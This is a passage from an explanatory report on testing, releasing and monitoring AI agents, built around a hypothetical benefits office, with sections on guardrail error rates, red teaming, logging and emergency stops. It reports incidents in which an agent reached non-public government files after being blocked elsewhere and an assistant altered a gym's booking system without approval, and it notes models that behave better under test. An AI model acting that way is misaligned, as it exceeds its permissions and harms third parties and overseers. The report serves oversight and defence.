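Related models probably also learn the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. Question difficulty explained little of that trend, and the paper does not establish the cause.

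Evidence is mixed on whether buying the second judge from another vendor helps. In Yang's test, a DeepSeek judge shared errors with an OpenAI judge and three Anthropic judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges did with one another. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got the most independent information from mixing leading commercial judges with open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). Even using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make such decisions.

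For the same reason, agreement between judges is weak evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examined tests that treat each judge's vote as a separate observation. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system was significantly better according to such a test but not according to a test that allowed for shared errors. If three judge models pass a refusal letter, the office shouldn't treat that as three independent confirmations.

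### The price in false alarms

Every added check also stops some good requests. If five checks each have a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the share of good requests that at least one of them stops is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Overlap lowers the total false-alarm rate, from 5% if the five checks never wrongly stop the same request to 1% if they all wrongly stop the same ones. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible false-alarm rate, but it can greatly underestimate the miss rate.

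Long tasks multiply the problem. With a false stop rate of 0.4% per step, the share of 100-step tasks with at least one false stop is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%,

again if the errors are independent from step to step. The 0.4% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Code, where a false stop usually costs only a retry. When Claude Code runs unattended, however, repeated blocks end the process, because there is no user to ask. A benefits agent that processes claims overnight could therefore leave work unfinished, so the office should count completed tasks as well as false stops.

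### Delay and running cost

*AgentBouncer* (2026) measured the cost and delay added by a guardrail that asks a language model to judge a coding agent's critical system calls. The guardrail requested an average of 7.8 judgements per task. It raised the cost by 38%, or $0.0036, and lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds. A competing design, AgentSentinel, called a model 63.7 times per task and raised the cost by 364%.

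The delay depends heavily on the type of check. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several designs on agents that control simulated robots. *StepGuard* (2026) and *AgentRedBench* (2026) each timed their own guard model on software agents.

| Type of check | Added delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Practically zero | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
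| Small classifier on an ordinary processor | 0.04 seconds per tool result (median) | *AgentRedBench* |
| One call to a trained guard model per check | 0.12–0.60 seconds per task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
| Guard model on every tool call | 0.6 seconds per call, 2.5 seconds per task | *StepGuard* |
| Designs that call general models, often several times | 7.6–22.8 seconds per task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
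| General model judging critical system calls | 48 seconds per task | *AgentBouncer* |

The tasks and hardware differed, so the rows give only a rough order. Running checks in parallel takes only as long as the slowest check, rather than the sum of all their delays. The office could run its input filter and injection detector in parallel, but the grounding check has to wait for the draft.

For most of the office's work, computing costs less than staff time. At *AgentBouncer*'s rate, checking 10,000 drafts a month would cost $36. If five checks together wrongly stopped 4.9% of the drafts and a caseworker spent six minutes on each, the false alarms would take 49 hours. Low computing use can even be a sign that a defence refuses too much. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one defence used less computing than a rival in a particular set-up but refused 76–100% of harmless prompts.

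### How many test cases are enough

A test without any failures doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

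The guard in *AgentRedBench* raised no false alarms on 110 harmless tool results, and the paper gives an upper bound of 2.7% (3/110) on the false-alarm rate. The guard could still make long tasks impractical. If the true rate were 2.7% and errors were independent, it would interrupt about 42% of tasks with 20 tool results.

When a test finds failures, the office needs more cases to support the same limit. The table shows the standard calculation for the error rates the office tolerates in refusal letters, rule look-ups and general questions.

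| Failures found | Cases needed for 1 in 200 | Cases needed for 1 in 500 | Cases needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 2,370 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 3,150 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 3,880 | 7,750 |

The office should choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result passes, the 95% no longer holds. The cases must also be separate. Fifty rewordings of each of 30 questions produce 1,500 replies, but these are not 1,500 separate cases, because if the rulebook search fails on one question, it will probably fail on most rewordings of that question.

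The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, so its bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts. Suppose 3,000 test letters contain no successful injection. A thief who then finds a wording that works can use it in every letter he sends, and the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to his success rate. Yang notes that an attacker who knows a rule layer can write an action that none of its rules matches, and that adaptive attacks have beaten published defences. Security needs separate tests in which people actively look for cases that fail.

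### Rare cases, languages and affected groups

A random sample of 3,000 messages works well for measuring false alarms but contains very few attacks. If 100 of the office's 100,000 monthly messages are hostile, the sample will include about three. To measure misses, the office therefore needs a separate set of attacks, written by staff or taken from past fraud. It cannot use that set to estimate how often real attacks occur.

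Testing also needs two sets of harmless messages, one of ordinary messages to show how much work false alarms will cause and one of messages that resemble attacks to show who is most likely to suffer from them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* found that a guardrail's false alarm rate changed with the difficulty of the harmless prompts. It describes a deliberately difficult set as a worst case that never represents the rate in real use.

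A random sample may include too few people from small groups to measure their error rates well. If 2% of refusals go to claimants who report domestic abuse, a sample of 1,300 letters includes about 26 to these claimants. Even with no errors in those 26, the upper bound on the group's error rate is about 11%. The office should set a quota for each group and language that matters, and weight the results by each group's real share when it calculates the overall rate. People who speak each language should write the questions in it, because translations from English leave out the spelling, slang and mixed languages of real messages.

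Grading is the most time-consuming part of the testing. If two caseworkers each spend two minutes on each of 1,500 replies, grading one language takes 100 hours of staff time. An office that can't spare those hours for a language has no evidence that the assistant is safe in it, and should send questions in that language to staff.

### Repeated runs and behaviour under test

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so IMDA recommends running each test several times and with small changes. Suppose the assistant drafts 95% of decisions correctly. It may get the same 5% of claims wrong every time, perhaps because a rule is missing, or it may get every claim wrong one time in 20. These problems need different fixes, and only repeated runs can distinguish them. In the second case, ten independent runs of one claim would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

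Repeated runs also reveal rare faults. If an error occurs in 2% of runs of a claim, testers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. That would be excessive for every claim, but reasonable for a few with severe consequences, such as one whose refusal would lead to an eviction. Ten runs each of 300 claims still count as 300 claims in the sample-size table.

Test conditions can change the results as much as chance does. When Yang's judges assessed actions one at a time instead of ten at a time, 10–16% of their verdicts changed. In another part of the study, a different version of the requested model answered 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of them the substitution was visible only in a log field. The benefits office should test the exact configuration it plans to release and record which model version answered each request.

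A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this can happen even when no evaluation is under way, and recommend varying conditions such as the timing and the presence of other agents. A claimant called "Test Person" with the account number 12345678 is obviously fake. Closed claims with the names and numbers changed are harder to tell from live ones. The office can also compare the assistant's error rate in tests with that in the silent trial. A large difference would suggest that the tests were too easy or that the model recognised them.

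### Red teaming

In red teaming, people try to make the system fail and change their approach after each attempt. At the benefits office, the testers would have a login, a telephone and the ability to upload documents, as a dishonest claimant or landlord does. They should also know how the guardrails work, because real attackers can learn much of this by trial and error. The office gives them concrete goals, such as paying an unapproved account or reading a stranger's file, and runs the exercise in the test environment.

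The attack success rate in such an exercise means little unless readers know how much effort the testers put in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which compares successive filters against misuse, reports how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per thousand queries and how many hours they needed to find one. "Four testers found no way to redirect a payment in 200 hours" is more informative than "0% of attacks succeeded", and it gives the office a baseline for the next exercise.

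The six agencies also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system. They might take the policy engine offline, delay the case-management system by a minute, or return an empty page from the rulebook. These faults can occur without an attacker, and testing them shows whether the checks fail closed. After each repair, the testers should try new attacks as well as the old one, because a filter may block only the exact wording they reported.

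### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the assistant processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a stage for a guardrail at Uber. The guardrail first monitored real traffic without blocking anything, and the team added legitimate requests that the original specification had missed to the list of permitted ones. A person should approve each addition, since the same traffic may include attacks.

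The benefits office could run its assistant on every new claim for a month while caseworkers decide the claims as usual, without seeing the assistant's drafts. Suppose the drafts and the decisions disagree on 600 of 10,000 claims. A senior caseworker reviews these without knowing which version came from the assistant, and also checks a sample of the claims where they agreed, because both may be wrong. The office can then estimate error rates for both the assistant and the caseworkers, which it needs to judge whether the assistant would make claimants better or worse off.

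Caseworkers don't see the drafts during a silent trial, so it can't measure automation bias, the tendency to trust the drafts too readily. The office can partly test for this in a rehearsal, in which caseworkers review drafts for closed claims before any live letter depends on them. A silent trial also tests conversations poorly, because the claimant's second message answers what the caseworker wrote rather than the system's draft.

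### Release in stages

First releasing the assistant for a small share of claims limits the harm from errors the tests missed. If 5% of its refusal letters were wrong, a full release would result in 100 wrong letters in a month with 2,000 refusals. Releasing it for one claim in 20 would result in five.

Organisations can limit a rollout stage by who uses the system, which tools it can use or which systems it can affect. According to IMDA, GovTech Singapore first gave coding agents only to its own staff, without connections to outside tools, and kept the agents away from critical systems. During this stage, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect more tools. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

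A new guardrail also needs a staged release. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the classifier as a research preview on one subscription plan, with other customers to follow. Anthropic later made it the default for several plans but left it optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. Early real traffic provides information that test sets can't. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, compares its filters partly by how often they refused requests in their first week of production.

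Each stage needs conditions for moving to the next and, as the six agencies advise, for withdrawing access after failures. The benefits office might start with general questions and rule look-ups, then add refusal drafts for one team, and add payments last, with low limits. Auditors should check a sample of each stage's decisions before the next begins rather than rely on complaints, because an overpayment may go unnoticed for a year.

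### A release decision for the benefits office

The results in the table are invented. The office set a pass mark for each error rate before testing, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate has to be below that mark.

| Item | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions: reply says whether the claimant qualifies | Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 of 3,000 | Pass |
| Rule look-up in English: reply misstates a rule | Below 1 in 500 | 1 of 2,400 | Pass |
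| Rule look-up in Polish | Below 1 in 500 | 0 of 1,500 | Pass |
| Rule look-up in Arabic | Below 1 in 500 | 12 of 1,500 | **Fail** |
| Refusal letters, after caseworkers' review in the rehearsal | Below 1 in 200 wrong | 2 of 1,300 | Pass |
| Forbidden payments | None, and no gap in the written rule | 0 of 400 attempts, including 50 with the engine offline | Pass |
| Correct replies that the grounding check holds back | Below 5% | 76 of 2,000 | Pass |
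| Red team: 200 hours | No unapproved payment and no access to a stranger's file | Neither; uploaded letters altered nine drafts | Pass |
| Time to reply | 95% within 15 seconds | 95% within 11 seconds | Pass |

The Arabic error rate is 0.8%, four times the limit. This problem would not show up in the overall error rate. If 4% of rule questions arrive in Arabic and the rest have the English error rate, the overall rate is about 0.07%, well within the limit.

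In 10 of the 12 wrong replies, the search had returned the income limit for single people when the question was about a couple. The grounding check then compared the reply with the same wrong passage and accepted it. The office could not have discovered this joint failure by testing the grounding check on correctly retrieved passages.

The office should keep the pass mark and go ahead with part of the release. It can begin the first stage in English and Polish and send Arabic questions about rules to a caseworker with an interpreter. Arabic speakers will wait longer for these answers, so the office needs enough interpreters and a date for the repair. The retest should use 1,500 new questions, because the engineers will have studied the old ones. If the repair replaces the search model, the office must also rerun the English and Polish tests, since the change could affect those results.

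The nine altered drafts don't block the release, because the red team's pass mark covered payments and file access. The office can use them as realistic errors to plant in its caseworkers' queue. The head of the service signs the decision, and the record lists the versions of the model, prompt, rulebook and filter settings that the results apply to.

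## Monitoring, stopping and repairing the system in use

The release tests cover one version of the assistant and one set of cases. After release, suppliers update their software, rules change, and claimants send kinds of documents that the tests did not include. Some errors will therefore reach claimants, and the benefits office needs records that let it find everyone affected.

### What to log

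The log should let someone who wasn't involved work out, a year later, why a claimant received a refusal.

| Item | What the office records | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message and uploads, with the time each arrived | Whether the claimant had sent the right evidence |
| Documents | The identity and version of each retrieved passage | Whether the model had the rule in force |
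| Model | The exact model version, prompt version and settings | Whether an update came before the error |
| Checks | Each check's version, threshold, score and verdict | Whether a check missed the error or never ran |
| Tool calls | The full request and the raw response | Whether the assistant or the tool made the mistake |
| Output | The draft and the letter that went out | Who introduced the wrong sentence |
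| Approver | Her name, the time and what her screen showed | Whether she could have seen the error |

All log entries for a request need the same request number, or nobody will be able to connect a payment to the payslip behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges. They also advise denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person's approval to delete log entries.

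Tools can act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors, so the agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with records from independent monitors. For example, the office could compare the payment service's list of payments with the assistant's log each evening and investigate any payment that appears in only one.

Agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, so the important entries are hard to find. If the office stores each item in the table as a separate field, staff can search for every decision that used a particular version of a tool. The model's long working notes can go into cheaper storage.

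### Keeping the log private

A complete log would put wages, illnesses and accounts of violence in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read them. The office can avoid most of this copying by referring to documents it already holds. The claimant's payslip is already in her file, so the log needs only the document's number, its version and a hash to show whether it has been altered. A hash cannot restore a deleted payslip, so the office must keep the file as long as the log entry. Hashes of short items, such as account numbers, also need a secret key, because otherwise an attacker could hash every possible number and look for a match.

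Most monitoring can use codes and counts without names. An investigator who needs the full record should have to enter the case number and a reason, and the system should log the access.

An office may have to delete personal data from logs that nobody can alter. One solution is to encrypt each claimant's entries with a separate key. When the retention period ends, the office destroys the key, and the entries become unreadable even in backups.

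### Which failures are common

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies 1,196 failures that developers reported publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub and 397 from research papers. The table gives some of the largest differences between the two collections.

| Type of failure | Share on GitHub | Share in papers |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
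| The agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Input arrives in the wrong format | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Of the GitHub failures, 77.3% arose while the agent was carrying out its task and only 5.9% while it was planning. The agent was mainly responsible for 51.7% and outside conditions for 47.5%. A failed tool call can have either cause. If the benefits assistant's request for a claimant's record fails, the assistant may have invented the case number, or the case-management system may be down. Engineers can tell which happened only if the log contains the raw request and response. They need to know because rewriting the prompt won't help if the case-management system is down.

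Li and colleagues warn that these shares don't estimate how often failures happen in practice. Developers report the failures they can see, such as a crashed tool that produces an error message. They would rarely report a well-written refusal based on the wrong income, because it produces no such message. Most of the GitHub reports also date from before mid-2025, but the categories still fitted 68 of 69 failures from later papers.

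### Alerts and samples

Monitoring should immediately alert a person to events that should never happen, such as a request to pay an unapproved account or an unexplained change in the assistant's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise prioritizing cases where a guardrail fired or a reviewer refused an action.

An absence of flags can also be a warning. The input filter in the earlier example flags about 1,094 messages a month, or about 36 a day, so a day without any flags almost certainly means that the filter has stopped working.

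Other alerts depend on rates, which vary by chance. Suppose the assistant drafts 476 decisions each working day and 20% are refusals. The office would expect about 95 refusals, with a standard deviation of

√(476 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 8.7.

An alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 121 refusals. If a fault doubled the number of refusals, the alert would catch it within a day. But a fault that raised the refusal rate from 20% to 21% would add only five refusals a day, so the alert would probably not go off for months.

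To find small faults, staff have to examine cases that passed every check. Suppose 2% of refusal letters are wrong and an auditor examines 50 at random each week. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong letter is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

in the first week and 95% within three weeks. By then about 28 wrong letters will have gone out. The office can shorten the delay by sampling more heavily after a change, or among groups with unusual documents. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees, so she should work from the original payslip and the rule.

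### Eighty-eight days on an Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines during an internal evaluation reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The delays in discovering and reporting the incident are relevant to anyone who runs agents. Because the agent was not a deployed benefits or health application, the incident is not evidence of how often such applications fail.

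According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Another government body's access controls blocked its first attempt to get non-public data, but nothing stopped it from turning to the Medicare portal, which had a security flaw. The agent copied aggregate statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information.

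The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about 54 days later, after a review of past runs. OpenAI first told someone outside the company 29 days after that, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email and 88 days after the agent entered. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

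The agency also lost time because OpenAI sent its report to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before staff began to validate it. They also searched the agency's own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described, which is sensible whenever the party at fault is also the main source of information.

OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). It now monitors its tests in real time, and an alarm sounds if a model contacts the internet in an unplanned way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive said this change was why the company could notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access,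 in which an agent entered a crime-statistics research database. The improvement is large if this account is right, but the account comes from OpenAI itself.

In November 2026 Australia's government said it would make AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that the review behind the announcement creates no duty by itself and sets no start date. The benefits office shouldn't wait for a law. Its contract with the supplier can set a deadline for reporting incidents and name a phone number that somebody answers at weekends.

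### A booking that another customer paid for

An AI assistant in everyday use removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that the assistant had also changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The booking limit was a safeguard, but the assistant could get round it. The directorate published its notice a day after a news report about the incident, but didn't say how long the change had gone unnoticed or whether anyone had repaired it.

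Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of error, because the person harmed wasn't using the assistant and had no reason to suspect it. At the benefits office, software could compare the queue for emergency help before and after each of the assistant's actions, and alert staff if any other claimant has moved down.

### Reducing permissions and failing closed

An alert sent at night may go unread for hours, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the benefits assistant twice requests a payment to an unapproved account, the policy engine could withdraw the assistant's payment tool but let it keep answering questions about forms. Only a person should be able to restore the permission.

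An attacker could exploit this rule by sending forged letters until the office stopped all payments. The first restriction should therefore cover only the claim in question. It should extend to the whole service if the same behaviour appears in several unrelated claims.

Operators need to decide separately for each function whether it should fail closed. If the grounding check is offline, the assistant can still show claimants the text of a rule, but letters that state amounts have to wait until the check is working again. A check that doesn't respond within its time limit counts as offline, because otherwise heavy traffic could disable a guardrail without anyone noticing.

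Refusing to act also causes harm. The office makes about 190 payments each working day, so an outage on a Friday could leave about 190 households without money over the weekend. The duty manager can still make urgent payments by hand. When the engine is running again, it should recheck each waiting request, because the case may have closed or a caseworker may have paid the rent by hand during the outage.

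### A stop that reaches everything

Switching off the chat window doesn't stop letters waiting to print, scheduled payments, or a second agent still working on a delegated task. The office also shouldn't rely on telling the model to stop, because the model might not follow the instruction.

A more reliable way to stop the system is to revoke its permissions. The policy engine gives every permission a generation number, say 41, which queued and delegated tasks inherit. When a manager presses stop, the engine raises the number to 42, and the payment, printing and case-management systems reject any request that carries 41. This requires a record of which agent delegated which task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording these delegations and giving each one an expiry time, which also limits how long a task missed by the stop can continue to use its permissions.

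Payments that caseworkers have already approved still have to reach people. Stopping the assistant should move these payments to a list that staff can check and release without it. In a drill, staff could queue 20 test payments, delegate three tasks, press stop and count what still runs.

### Rollback and changes that need new tests

A rollback returns the system to a version known to work. The office should keep the model, prompt, tools and settings of each tested release together, because an old prompt with a new model is an untested combination. The rulebook is an exception, since restoring September's copy in October could bring back an expired income limit. A rollback also can't recall letters the faulty version has already sent.

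IMDA recommends formal change management because small changes can have large effects, especially in complex systems. IT Brew's *Agentic AI* quotes a lawyer who advises putting every new agent through the same process. The table sets out a reasonable minimum for the benefits office.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a supplier's update | Almost any behaviour, including the guards' | The full release tests |
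| Prompt | The assistant starts to give verdicts on eligibility | All conversation and drafting tests, in each language |
| Documents | An old and a new rule overlap | Questions about the changed rule and any rule that refers to it |
| Tools | A field changes its meaning | Tool calls, forbidden payments, and drafts that use the tool |
| Thresholds | Fewer misses but more wrongful refusals, or the reverse | Miss and false alarm rates, for each affected group |

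Threshold changes are the easiest to test, because software can apply a new threshold to scores from earlier test cases without running the model again. Rerunning a fixed set of cases every week can also reveal an unannounced update by a supplier. The office still needs samples of live cases, because the fixed set won't show that a large employer has redesigned its payslips.

### One wrong refusal, from complaint to correction

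Suppose that on 3 August the supplier updates the tool that reads payslips. The supplier describes the change as minor in the release note, and the office doesn't repeat its tests. After the update, the tool sometimes labels monthly pay as four-weekly.

A claimant's household earns $2,450 a month, below the couple's limit of $2,600. The software treats this as four weeks' pay and converts it to

$2,450 × 13 / 12 ≈ $2,654.

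The claimant fails the income test, so the assistant drafts a refusal. The caseworker sees $2,450 on the payslip and a plausible conversion beside it, and approves the letter. The letter also passes the grounding check, because the wrong figure is now in the claimant's file.

On 21 September the claimant phones to say that she is paid monthly. A second caseworker, who didn't approve the refusal, compares the payslip with the log and finds the wrong label in the tool's raw response. The office stops the assistant from drafting any decision that depends on a payslip and holds the letters already queued. The assistant still answers questions about rules. The caseworker reverses the refusal that afternoon, backdates the award to the original claim and arranges the first payment by hand. She also asks the claimant whether she is behind on her rent and, with the claimant's permission, phones the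 landlord.

The office then looks for other payslips with the same error. The log lists 520 that the new version labelled as four-weekly, and checking them at three minutes each takes 26 hours. Of these, 310 were actually monthly. The error inflated each of those incomes by a twelfth, so its effect depended on the household's real pay.

| Monthly pay of couples affected | Households | Effect of the error |
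|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,400 | 180 | Award too low, because awards fall as income rises |
| Above $2,400 and up to $2,600 | 36 | Wrongly refused |
| Above $2,600 | 94 | Rightly refused, but with the wrong income in the letter |

A search for refusals alone would have missed the 180 underpaid households. The actual search relies on the label "four-weekly", so it would miss any other mistake the update introduced. Staff therefore also recheck 300 randomly chosen decisions with other labels. If they find no errors, the error rate among all decisions with other labels is probably below 1%.

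The 36 wrong refusals were 1.1% of the roughly 3,230 the office issued in those seven weeks, more than twice its limit of 1 in 200. The weekly audits of 50 letters should have included about four of them. The auditor would not have noticed the errors because she compared each letter with the income in the file, which was wrong in the same way. She now starts with the payslip.

Engineers restore the old version of the tool and test it on the 310 misread payslips and a set of ordinary ones. Payslip decisions resume only after a manager has seen the results. The engineers also add these payslips to the permanent test set. The office reports the fault to the supplier, whose other customers may have it too, and checks whether the law requires it to notify anyone else.

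None of the 36 households has to appeal. Caseworkers make new decisions, pay the arrears from the original dates and send a letter written by staff that explains the mistake and how to claim for costs such as late fees. The 180 households receive the difference, and the 94 receive a corrected letter with a new period for appeal. Staff also correct the income in every file so that the next review doesn't repeat the error. They keep the old figure, marked as wrong, so that the refusal can still be explained. Two of the 36 households have moved and don't answer letters. Their cases stay open while a caseworker tries to reach them by phone and, if they have agreed to it, through the advice charity that helped them apply.
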